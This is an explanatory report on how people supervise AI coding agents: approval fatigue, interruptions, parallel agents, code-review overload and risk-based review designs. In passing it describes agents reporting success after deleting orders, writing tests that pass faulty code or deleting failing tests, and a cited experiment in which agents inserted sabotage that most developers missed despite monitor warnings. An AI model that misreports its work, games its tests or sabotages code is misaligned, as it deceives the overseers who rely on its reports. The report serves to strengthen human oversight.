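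*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches for rare targets (present in 1 to 30% of trials) with searches for more common ones (40 to 60%). Most of the rare-target conditions were between 2 and 5%, a range that includes the 2% fault rate in the worked example. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare. The average shift in criterion was 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The researchers found no reliable change in sensitivity.

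A leading explanation for missed failures is that people who expect few targets demand more evidence before they call something a target, and may also stop searching sooner. A reviewer who has approved 50 good changes in a row might similarly dismiss an odd line as harmless, or stop reading before reaching it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals were more likely to publish striking results. The analysis also covered fewer than half of the roughly 140 suitable effects, because the original papers didn't report enough data. The shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they were right, because the feedback kept reminding them that there was usually nothing to find. Code reviewers rarely get such immediate feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them.

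Mind wandering may account for much of people's tendency to miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. As the title states, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This would be hard to explain if people missed rare targets only because they deliberately changed their criterion for reporting one, although people who expect to find nothing may well let their minds wander more.

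The effect is hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Detection improved only when they inserted short periods with many targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. Software teams could apply the same idea by planting known faults among the changes that reviewers see.

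Searching in pairs can also fail in code review. If two reviewers each catch 80% of 20 faults and their misses are independent, together they will miss fewer than one fault on average. But both reviewers have learned from the same long series of good changes, and each may expect the other to be careful. They are therefore likely to miss the same faults, and the second review adds much less than it would if their misses were independent.

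People are more likely to miss each fault when faults are rare, but a more reliable agent still leaves fewer undetected faults in total. At Wolfe's miss rates, people reviewing 1,000 changes would miss 35 faults if half the changes were faulty, and 3 if only 1% were.

### More automation, worse recovery

The degree of automation also matters. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to find out how it affects people. They divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation has a higher degree if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. For example, an agent that collects error logs for the on-call responder has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the agent also names the likely cause, higher still if it recommends a restart, and highest if it restarts the service itself.

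The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Task performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
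| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Researchers found that more automation tended to improve performance and reduce workload as long as nothing went wrong. When the automation failed, people who had used more of it tended to perform worse. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall.

The results behind these averages varied a lot. Five experiments found that situation awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, so a team can't use them to estimate how much slower its engineers would be after a breakdown.

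The researchers found a much stronger pattern in a subset of six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. If they are right, an agent that explains a fault leaves the responder better prepared than one that also picks the repair. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have contributed to the −0.90 figure, so it is weak support for a general rule.

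The breakdowns in these experiments also differ from many agent failures. The automation stopped working completely, and the participant had to do the task by hand. An agent can keep working while it fails, for example by deleting customer orders and then reporting success. The results on breakdowns are therefore better evidence of how well an engineer can take over than of whether she will notice a failure. Situation awareness is closer to noticing, but some of the experiments measured it indirectly, by counting errors such as following wrong advice, which overlaps with measuring automation bias.

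### From laboratory displays to code

In most of these experiments, participants watched a display and knew what to look for. A code reviewer usually doesn't know what the fault will look like, so she has to work out what the code does, compare it with what the task required and imagine cases that nobody tested. This makes faults harder to recognise than a jump of a clock hand, but she also has more ways to find them, such as running the code, asking its owner a question or coming back the next day. Miss rates from laboratory searches therefore can't be assumed to apply to code review.

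Jamieson and Skraaning take this objection further. Replying to another researcher, Kaber, they doubt that experiments on degrees of automation can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather draw principles from studying complex work itself. Their argument is a good reason not to apply the correlations to software teams, but a weaker objection to the basic mechanisms, since versions of them have appeared in tasks as different as listening to tones and simulated air traffic control.

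Evidence from developers who use agents supports the same conclusion, but it is less exact. Mitchell and colleagues apply the older research to agents and argue that overseers can't keep up with the volume and speed of agents' plans, commands and output. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. For coding agents, it draws on Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers who relied on these assumptions would miss the fault in the address page that lets customers make changes after the parcel has left, if the plan sounded right and nobody had written a test for that case.

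The interviews show that developers take such shortcuts, but not how many faults they miss as a result. To measure this, researchers would have to give developers AI-written changes with known faults and count both the faults they catch and their false alarms. They could vary the share of faulty changes to test whether developers miss more faults when faults are rare, and show only some developers the agent's report of success to test for automation bias.

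Professionals miss rare targets too, though one might expect them to do better than the students who took part in most experiments. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. Onnasch and colleagues likewise saw no sign that expertise changed their results, but only three of their 18 experiments used experts. Expertise may still raise sensitivity, since a developer who knows the payment code well can recognise a fault that a newcomer would miss. But it doesn't necessarily make her more willing to suspect the next change after a hundred good ones.

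It can also be reasonable to check a reliable system less. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, reviewing all 1,000 changes takes 500 hours and catches 16 faults, or about 31 hours per fault. If a typical fault takes two hours to repair after release and does little harm, the team is wasting its time. If only 0.2% of the changes were faulty, each fault caught would take more than 300 hours of review. People who seem complacent in an experiment may be dividing their attention sensibly between several tasks.

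Engineers should decide how closely to check a change by the damage it could do as well as by how often the agent is wrong, because even a rare fault could wipe out the customer database. They also need to keep checking to know how often the agent is wrong. Engineers who stop checking find out about mistakes only when they cause visible trouble, so they will tend to think the agent more reliable than it is.

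## Supervising agents while they work

An owner can catch a mistake during a run only if it appears on screen while there is still time to act. Coding agents generally display a plan, some reasoning text, commands, file changes, and requests for permission. When the online shop's agent prepares its sample orders, the plan may contain only the words "fill the test database". The command that follows includes the database's address, and an owner who reads it can see that it is the live database.

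Reasoning text is the model's running account of what it is doing and why. It is easier to follow than a list of commands, but less reliable. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent confidently gave the wrong reason for its actions about 10% of the time. If the reasoning text doesn't match the commands, the owner should rely on the commands.

Hardly anyone can read everything a coding agent writes as it works. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while an average adult reads about five. Participants in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues mostly glanced at the logs and relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Such signs can reveal that an agent is off track, but an agent may delete a database table in a second, before anyone could notice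 a sign like that.

During a run, the owner can watch, leave the agent running, redirect it with a new instruction, or stop it. Redirecting keeps the work done so far, but two participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found it unreliable. One said the agent doesn't get back on track even with the right context, so he has to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. But stopping an agent may leave a job half done, with some of the shop's addresses in the new table and the rest in the old one.

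Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 57% said they watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. They intervened mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be less common than misunderstandings, or developers may be worse at noticing them, but the survey doesn't show which.

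### Approving actions without looking closely

A permission request gives the owner time to think, because the agent waits for an answer. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. It warns of approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve requests stop paying close attention to them.

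Careful users could produce the same 93% acceptance rate as inattentive ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user accepts 930. A careful user might have refused all 10 harmful requests, along with 60 harmless ones that looked suspicious. An inattentive user might have refused 70 at random and let through about nine of the harmful ones. To measure approval fatigue, researchers would need to know which requests were harmful and how many of those users refused.

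Wu and colleagues instead asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), but the interval is wide enough that careful code reviewers might still be noticeably less likely to approve actions this way.

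Inspecting diffs, which show which lines changed, was the main exception. Developers who did this were less likely to let through four of the seven types, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. They propose that agents also preview which files or data a command will affect, but they did not test this.

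Developers who knew about the dangers of agents didn't seem to review their actions more closely. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and for how they were recruited. Even the 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven types of action. People who approve freely may see more incidents as a result. Still, these findings give little reason to think that warnings about past incidents will make developers more careful.

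Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received, and they weren't significantly more or less likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. If a careless approval causes damage a week later, most of these teams may have trouble finding out which action caused it.

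Supervision is also mentally demanding. Although 83% of respondents said that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of the sample reported both. Respondents most often gave these ratings to understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

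All of these are self-reports, and the answers about approvals are also hard to interpret. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it is reasonable. Some developers also keep lists of actions that need no approval, which affects how many requests they see, but the researchers didn't ask about those lists.

The sample is also unusual. The researchers recruited current agent users through social media posts (mostly on LinkedIn), referrals, and Prolific, a service that pays people to answer surveys. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, discarding 251 of the rest because people finished too quickly to have answered carefully. About 64% of respondents lived in the United States. The main results went in the same direction across recruitment channels, but the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

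Long and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with agents that inserted sabotage. According to their summary, 94% failed to detect it. When a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't thought much about the alerts. The experiment involved code rather than permission requests, but it shows that on-screen warnings may do little once people are used to clicking past them.

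### Automatic approval and interruptions

Users can also turn off the approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience, using records from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

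Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, but once they turn off approval requests they have to watch the agent and step in. The reasons for interruptions partly support this view by showing that at least some experienced users were paying attention. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

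The same figures could also mean that people become less careful. Automatic approval removes a check from every action in a session, and even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The Decoder's report on the study concluded that they "don't intervene much more often". Interrupting an agent works only if the owner reads the command before it finishes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and someone answering email may not look up until the turn is over.

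Anthropic offers other explanations for the rise in interruptions: experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings lead newcomers to approve each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since those who disliked the tool or had a bad accident with it would probably have left earlier. At Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so a drop in interventions can mean that fewer are needed.

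Settling this would require counting both refused requests and interruptions, then checking how many harmful actions got past both. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to do this. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people review requests less closely if they also watch the agent and interrupt it, but leave this for future studies to test.

Selective intervention probably works well for catching slow mistakes but poorly for sudden ones. If the shop's agent starts redesigning the whole checkout page, the owner has several minutes to notice, but she would have no time to stop a command that deletes the customer database. So it would make sense to let agents take reversible actions freely and require approval for the rest. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents of Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the owner had to approve only those, she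 would get about eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough to read properly. But a language model made that estimate from limited context, and an action that one team can undo may be permanent for a team without backups.

An agent can also pause on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. But Anthropic admits that the agent may not stop at the right moments. For example, an agent that has confused the test database with the live one has no reason to ask, because it doesn't know it has made a mistake.

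### Where developers refuse autonomy

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, studied where developers think the limits should be. They asked 448 developers at Microsoft which parts of their work they wanted AI to play the biggest role in over the next one to three years, and which parts they didn't want it to handle. Three language models sorted the 1,535 answers by the most autonomy each person would accept, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with them. The scale had five levels:

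1. AI has no part in the task.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it.
5. AI decides and acts alone.

In 74% of answers, the limit was level 3 or lower. In another 10% it was a human veto, and in the remaining 16% it was virtually no human control. So most of these developers want to approve the work before it takes effect, though Wu and colleagues' results suggest that many people with this power use it carelessly.

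The limits depended on the task. The typical answer was level 3 for coding, testing and infrastructure, and level 2 for design, planning, mentoring and communication. Some developers wanted no AI in mentoring. Developers were also less willing to let AI produce work they felt accountable for, and one explained that approving a code review "puts my name on it".

Mentally demanding work had the opposite effect. The odds that developers would let AI make the decisions rose by about 20% for each standard deviation increase in how demanding they rated the task. Hard decisions are often hard to check, so developers may be giving up control where they are least able to spot a mistake.

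The autonomy developers gave agents varied more between developers than between tasks. Wu and colleagues' respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Choudhuri and colleagues' data are partly consistent with this. The type of task, developers' feelings about it and their measured traits together explained about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy they accepted. Allowing each developer a personal baseline raised this to 49%.

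A team that lets its members choose their own permissions may have one engineer who reviews every command an agent runs on a shop's payment system and another who lets the agent run them all without approval. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions need approval. This agreement matters more because not everyone adjusts their caution to the risk of the task.

Choudhuri and colleagues asked people at one company with a strongly pro-AI culture what they wished for, and excluded 412 whose written answers contained too little to classify. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 answers, developers wanted more reliable work. In about 59%, they wanted at least one of three other things: limits on what the agent can do, a clearer view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its mistakes.

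### How many agents one person can supervise

While one agent works, its owner can start another. Researchers who study people controlling several robots estimate how far this can go with a formula called fan-out:

number of agents = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long an agent works usefully before it needs its owner. Attention time is how long the owner then spends on it, for example checking the result and giving the next instruction. If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the owner can attend to four others like it while it runs, and so can supervise five in total. The owner is then busy for the whole of each 25-minute cycle.

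In practice, agents also wait. One may finish while its owner is busy with another, and the owner then has to notice that it has stopped and remember what it was doing. A stricter version of the formula adds this waiting to the attention time. With 5 minutes of waiting per cycle, this gives 20 ÷ (5 + 5) + 1, or three agents. The formula counts all waiting as the owner's time, which is right for minutes spent rereading a log but not for minutes when the agent sits in a queue. Three agents need only 15 minutes of actual attention in each 30-minute cycle, so the owner may have time to spare.

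The formula assumes that all agents take about the same time, that their requests arrive at even intervals, that they don't interfere with one another, and that nothing bad happens while an agent is unattended. Two agents editing the same file, or one deleting orders in its third minute, would violate these assumptions. Fan-out therefore estimates how many agents a person can keep busy, which may be many more than that person can supervise safely.

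Attention time is also partly a choice. By the formula, an owner who checks each result for one minute instead of five can run 21 agents, but the formula doesn't account for missed mistakes. Reading everything an agent writes takes at least six times as long as the agent takes to write it. The formula then gives about 1.2, so an owner who reads everything has time for only one agent.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Running three at a time was most common, and most people's maximum was between three and eight. One participant, who ran five or six, was nearly always answering questions or redirecting an agent. Others discovered that an agent had been waiting for their answer without their knowing. The participants used five main practices to keep control: planning which tasks could run side by side,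 isolating tasks so that agents didn't edit the same files, logging what each agent had done, observing all the agents in one place, and deciding which needed help first.

The researchers then built a tool, ParallelPilot, around these practices. Its planning page warns the user when two tasks would change the same file or when one depends on another. A logger keeps summaries of each agent's work, and a dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

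To test ParallelPilot, 16 people from the company each worked on two small projects for 20 minutes, once with ParallelPilot and once with only their usual kind of coding agent. Each project had six tasks, and the researchers varied the order of the projects and tools.

| Result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
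| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |

Participants completed tasks 63% faster and said that keeping track of the agents took less effort. The dashboard probably reduced the waiting time in the fan-out formula, but the planning page may have helped just as much, and the experiment can't separate the two. Participants didn't report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. They could see more easily when an agent needed them, but judging or correcting its work was no easier.

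The test was short, and 15 of the 16 participants described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. They also didn't have to review code, handle pull requests or merge the agents' changes. A real team would have to do all of that for every task the agents finished, so the 63% is weak evidence of how much sooner the software would be ready to release.

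## Reviewing agents' changes before release

Code review is usually the last chance for a person to stop an agent's faulty change before it reaches customers. Reviewers have more time than someone watching the agent work, but they mostly see only the finished change.

### A review step by step

When the online shop's agent submits its change to delivery addresses, the reviewer reads the owner's task before the agent's summary, because the summary describes what the agent thought the task was. She can then check the change against the task's two limits, on late edits and on the payment code.

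The reviewer then looks at the size of the change. The list of changed files takes a few seconds to read and shows whether the agent kept to its task. If the task was an address form and the agent edited 40 files, she can ask for smaller pieces before spending an hour reviewing the change.

She runs the tests herself and checks which cases they cover. One test should try to edit the address of a parcel that has already left. She also looks for old tests that the agent changed or deleted, since removing a failing test can make the whole suite pass.

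Reading the code takes longest. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he first gets an overall view, then goes to the most important areas and leaves small corrections for later. Changed lines can look fine on their own but break a rule that the rest of the program follows. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) describes an invented web application where all access to the database must go through one dedicated part of the code. An agent asked to speed up the product catalogue queries the database directly. The program gets faster and the tests pass, and the diff shows only a new import and a query, so a reviewer who doesn't know the rule has no reason to object. The paper proposes giving agents such rules in machine-readable form and showing reviewers where the agent's reasoning departs from them, but it doesn't test this on reviewers.

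Deleted lines need as much attention as added ones. Old programs often contain clumsy code, such as a delay or an apparently pointless second check, that prevents a rare fault nobody documented. An agent may remove this code as cleanup, so the reviewer should find out why it was there.

For security, the reviewer asks whether a customer could change someone else's address by altering the order number in a request, and whether the agent added passwords or unfamiliar libraries. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, found that agents' code was less likely than human code to contain a security smell, a pattern that often signals a weakness (odds ratio 0.63). The difference came mainly from fewer passwords written into the code and fewer commands that run text as code. A missing check on who owns an order is a different kind of mistake,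 and the reviewer would probably have to think to look for it herself.

Operational effects are what the change will do to the live service. The database might stop taking orders while its table changes, the warehouse might print the label before it receives the corrected address, or the team might be unable to roll back once customers have saved addresses in the new format. Tests on a small sample database may not reveal any of these problems.

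Finally, she approves the version she has read. If the agent then makes another correction, she has to look again. Two of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they re-review the code after every such fix because the agent may have changed other things too. An approval also doesn't show how closely anyone read the code. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studied a fintech startup whose records couldn't show whether its two engineers read every changed line, so the researchers had to ask them.

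### When the agent writes the tests

Few reviewers complete all these steps for every change. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often relied on passing tests instead. One said that results are easier to review than code. Another thought nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they covered everything the product was meant to do.

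That condition fails if the agent writes the tests and nobody examines them. Suppose the agent misreads the task and lets customers edit an address until the parcel is delivered. It may then write a test that passes only if a customer can edit the address of a parcel in transit. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code. Even if the agent reads the task correctly, tests it writes by looking at its finished code may just record what the code does.

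A passing test is evidence that a change is sound only to the extent that the test would fail on faulty code. In a hypothetical set of 100 changes, 10 are faulty, and the tests never reject a sound change. If someone writes the tests from the original task and they catch 8 of the faulty changes, then 92 changes pass, of which 2 (about 2%) are faulty. If the agent writes tests that share most of its misunderstandings and catch only 3, then 97 pass, of which 7 (about 7%) are faulty. Passing the agent's tests lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 7%, which is too little to justify skipping review.

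A reviewer can check whether the tests catch errors by breaking the code on purpose. For example, if she removes a line that blocks late edits and every test still passes, the tests don't cover that rule. She can also write the few most important test cases herself before seeing the agent's tests.

Developers also took two shortcuts that make weak tests more dangerous. They skimmed the agent's output, explanations and summaries for anything odd, and they trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line and thought they "looked legit", but a developer in that position may be no better at judging the tests than the code. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed, although both agents could have misread it the same way.

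### What happened when output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company would measure this by merged pull requests (changes added to the shared code) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

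| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline, but not all of the increase was due to AI. By the researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, adopting AI and continuing to use it raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

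The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Since people reviewed a smaller share of them, the number each reviewer looked at probably grew by less, perhaps 60%. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, but it's unlikely that twice as many changes suddenly needed no comment.

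He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, this would mean roughly five times as many that never merged, and some of those also took reviewers' time. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If agents had begun to break the product regularly and reviewers had approved those changes, engineers would probably have reverted a larger share of them. But the number of reverts can grow even when the share is flat or falling. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times.

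Many faults also never lead to a revert, because engineers may repair them with a new change or not notice them at all. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers had no record of which files each change touched, so they couldn't connect a fix to the change that made it necessary. Reverts also don't measure outages, or code that becomes harder to maintain over several years.

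Automated review expanded in the same months, and the models improved. Either change could have made up for the comments that people no longer wrote, so it would also be wrong to conclude that human review had been useless.

### Review times and defects in other projects

At this company, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the end of the process, and drew about 9% more human comments. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and allowed for size.

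Public projects show the opposite. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than human ones in every month it covered. Agents' pull requests were also less likely to be reviewed, though that gap was closing. Part of the explanation is that many are merged with little time for anyone to read them. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes, while those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that agents' changes may also be narrower and so easier to check.

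There is less data on defects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that people reverted changes by OpenAI's agent Codex about half as often as changes by humans, but quality varied between companies' agents, and the data end in July 2025. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, in which acceptance was a weak indicator of code quality after the merge. None of these figures measures the share of faults that reviewers catch.

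### A queue with one reviewer

Simple arithmetic shows why extra changes can overwhelm a reviewer quite suddenly. Imagine one person who reviews for six hours a day and needs 30 minutes per change on average, which gives a capacity of 12 a day. Changes arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies randomly. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to the end of the review is

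average time = 1 ÷ (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

in working days. At 9 changes a day this is a third of a day, or 2 working hours, of which an hour and a half is waiting. At 11 a day it is a full day, or 6 working hours. So 22% more work makes each change take three times as long. Reviewers lose capacity whenever the queue is empty, and they can't save that time for an afternoon when five changes arrive at once.

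If output doubles from 9 to 18 changes a day, the formula no longer applies, because more work arrives than the reviewer can do. The backlog grows by 6 changes a day, so it reaches 30 after a working week and keeps growing.

Corrections can overload the reviewer even if the team adds no agents. If a third of those 9 daily changes come back once for a full second review, she has 12 reviews to do each day, which takes all of her time, and the average wait again grows without limit.

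Skimming shortens the queue. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each change can review 24 a day, so with 18 arriving, a change takes an average of one hour to get through review, half as long as before output doubled. A manager who watches only the waiting time would see an improvement, but the faults the reviewer missed would appear later, if at all.

In real teams, changes arrive in bursts, reviewers do urgent ones first, and several people share the work, so the exact hours shouldn't be taken literally. But the company in He and colleagues' study had a similar problem. Before output rose, the slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them were completed without a human comment.

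### Ways to organise review

A team that can't review every change carefully has to decide where to spend its reviewers' time. The main options require different resources and fail in different ways.

| Design | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People review only risky changes | Sorting the changes and keeping the rules up to date | A dangerous change gets a low-risk label |
| Smaller changes | More handling for each piece | Each piece is fine but they don't work together |
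| Two reviewers | Twice the reading time | Both miss the same fault, or each relies on the other |
| Senior approval | Time of the most experienced engineers | The senior engineer skims, or doesn't know the code |
| Automated review that passes selected cases to people | False alarms and upkeep | The tool misses a fault and no person looks |

The most direct way to shorten the queue is to have people review only the riskier changes. If 7 of the 18 daily changes can safely skip human review, the remaining 11 take about 6 hours each. If 9 can skip it, the average returns to 2 hours. But it is hard to know which changes are safe. A one-line change to a setting can shut down the shop, so the number of lines is a poor guide on its own. It makes more sense to judge changes by what they could damage, and to send any that touch payments, permissions or stored data to a person.

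A change's history may also help. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) studied which agent pull requests needed a fix after merging. Within the same project, a change with ten times as many commits (saved sets of edits) had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. Time under review made no significant difference. Hard tasks probably cause both the extra commits and the later faults, but the commit count could still be a useful warning. Teams can also review a random sample of the changes they normally let through, which would show whether their rules are missing anything.

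Small changes are easier to understand and undo, but splitting a change into pieces adds review work. Suppose the 9 changes a day become 27 pieces, each needing 10 minutes to read and 5 minutes to recall the task and run the tests. The reviewer can finish only 24 pieces a day, so the queue that took 2 hours keeps growing. Splitting takes the agent almost no effort, but it takes up more of the reviewer's time. Someone also has to check the finished feature as a whole.

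If two people review every change, 18 changes a day take 18 hours of reading. Three people with six hours each would have no slack, so the team would need at least four. Since people who expect faults to be rare tend to miss them, a second person doing the same reading may catch fewer additional faults than the team hopes. It is probably better for the two reviewers to check different things. For example, one could check the database change and the other could check who is allowed to edit an order.

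Requiring senior approval gives the review work to the people with the least time for it. If six engineers each submit three changes a day to the same senior colleague, her queue is as overloaded as the one in the example, and she has no time for other work. A rule that applies only to junior engineers may also miss the people who rely on agents most. In JetBrains' survey, experienced developers were more likely to let agents write over 80% of their code.

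Automated reviewers are the only design here that can keep up with agents, but they may share the writing model's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 20 faults, and an automated reviewer catches 80% of the faults it can recognise. If it can recognise all 20, 4 escape. If the reviewer shares the writing model's misconceptions behind 10 of them, it catches 8 of the other 10, and 12 escape. Running it again can catch at most 2 more. People can't catch the 10 it doesn't recognise, because they see only the cases it refers to them.

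It isn't clear how often this happens in code review, but research on scientific papers suggests the concern is realistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. Reviewers who find the same problems may well also miss the same problems, although the overlap figures don't prove this. AI reviewers were still useful alongside people, as 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct.

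Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap, and a check that works in a different way should reduce it further. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes a technique from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to analyse what a program can do. Brooker claims it finds rare bugs that the most advanced models miss, but this is a company's account of its own technique. Logical checks also need someone to state the rule correctly. If the rule lets customers edit an address until delivery, a proof will confirm that the faulty page complies.

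### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail business reportedly tried several of these designs after a series of outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the shop had four serious incidents in one week. On 5 March, customers couldn't use the checkout or see prices for six hours. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in that outage, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider and Amazon's internal documents. In another incident, on 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. The documents reportedly listed Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as one cause of the 2 March incident.

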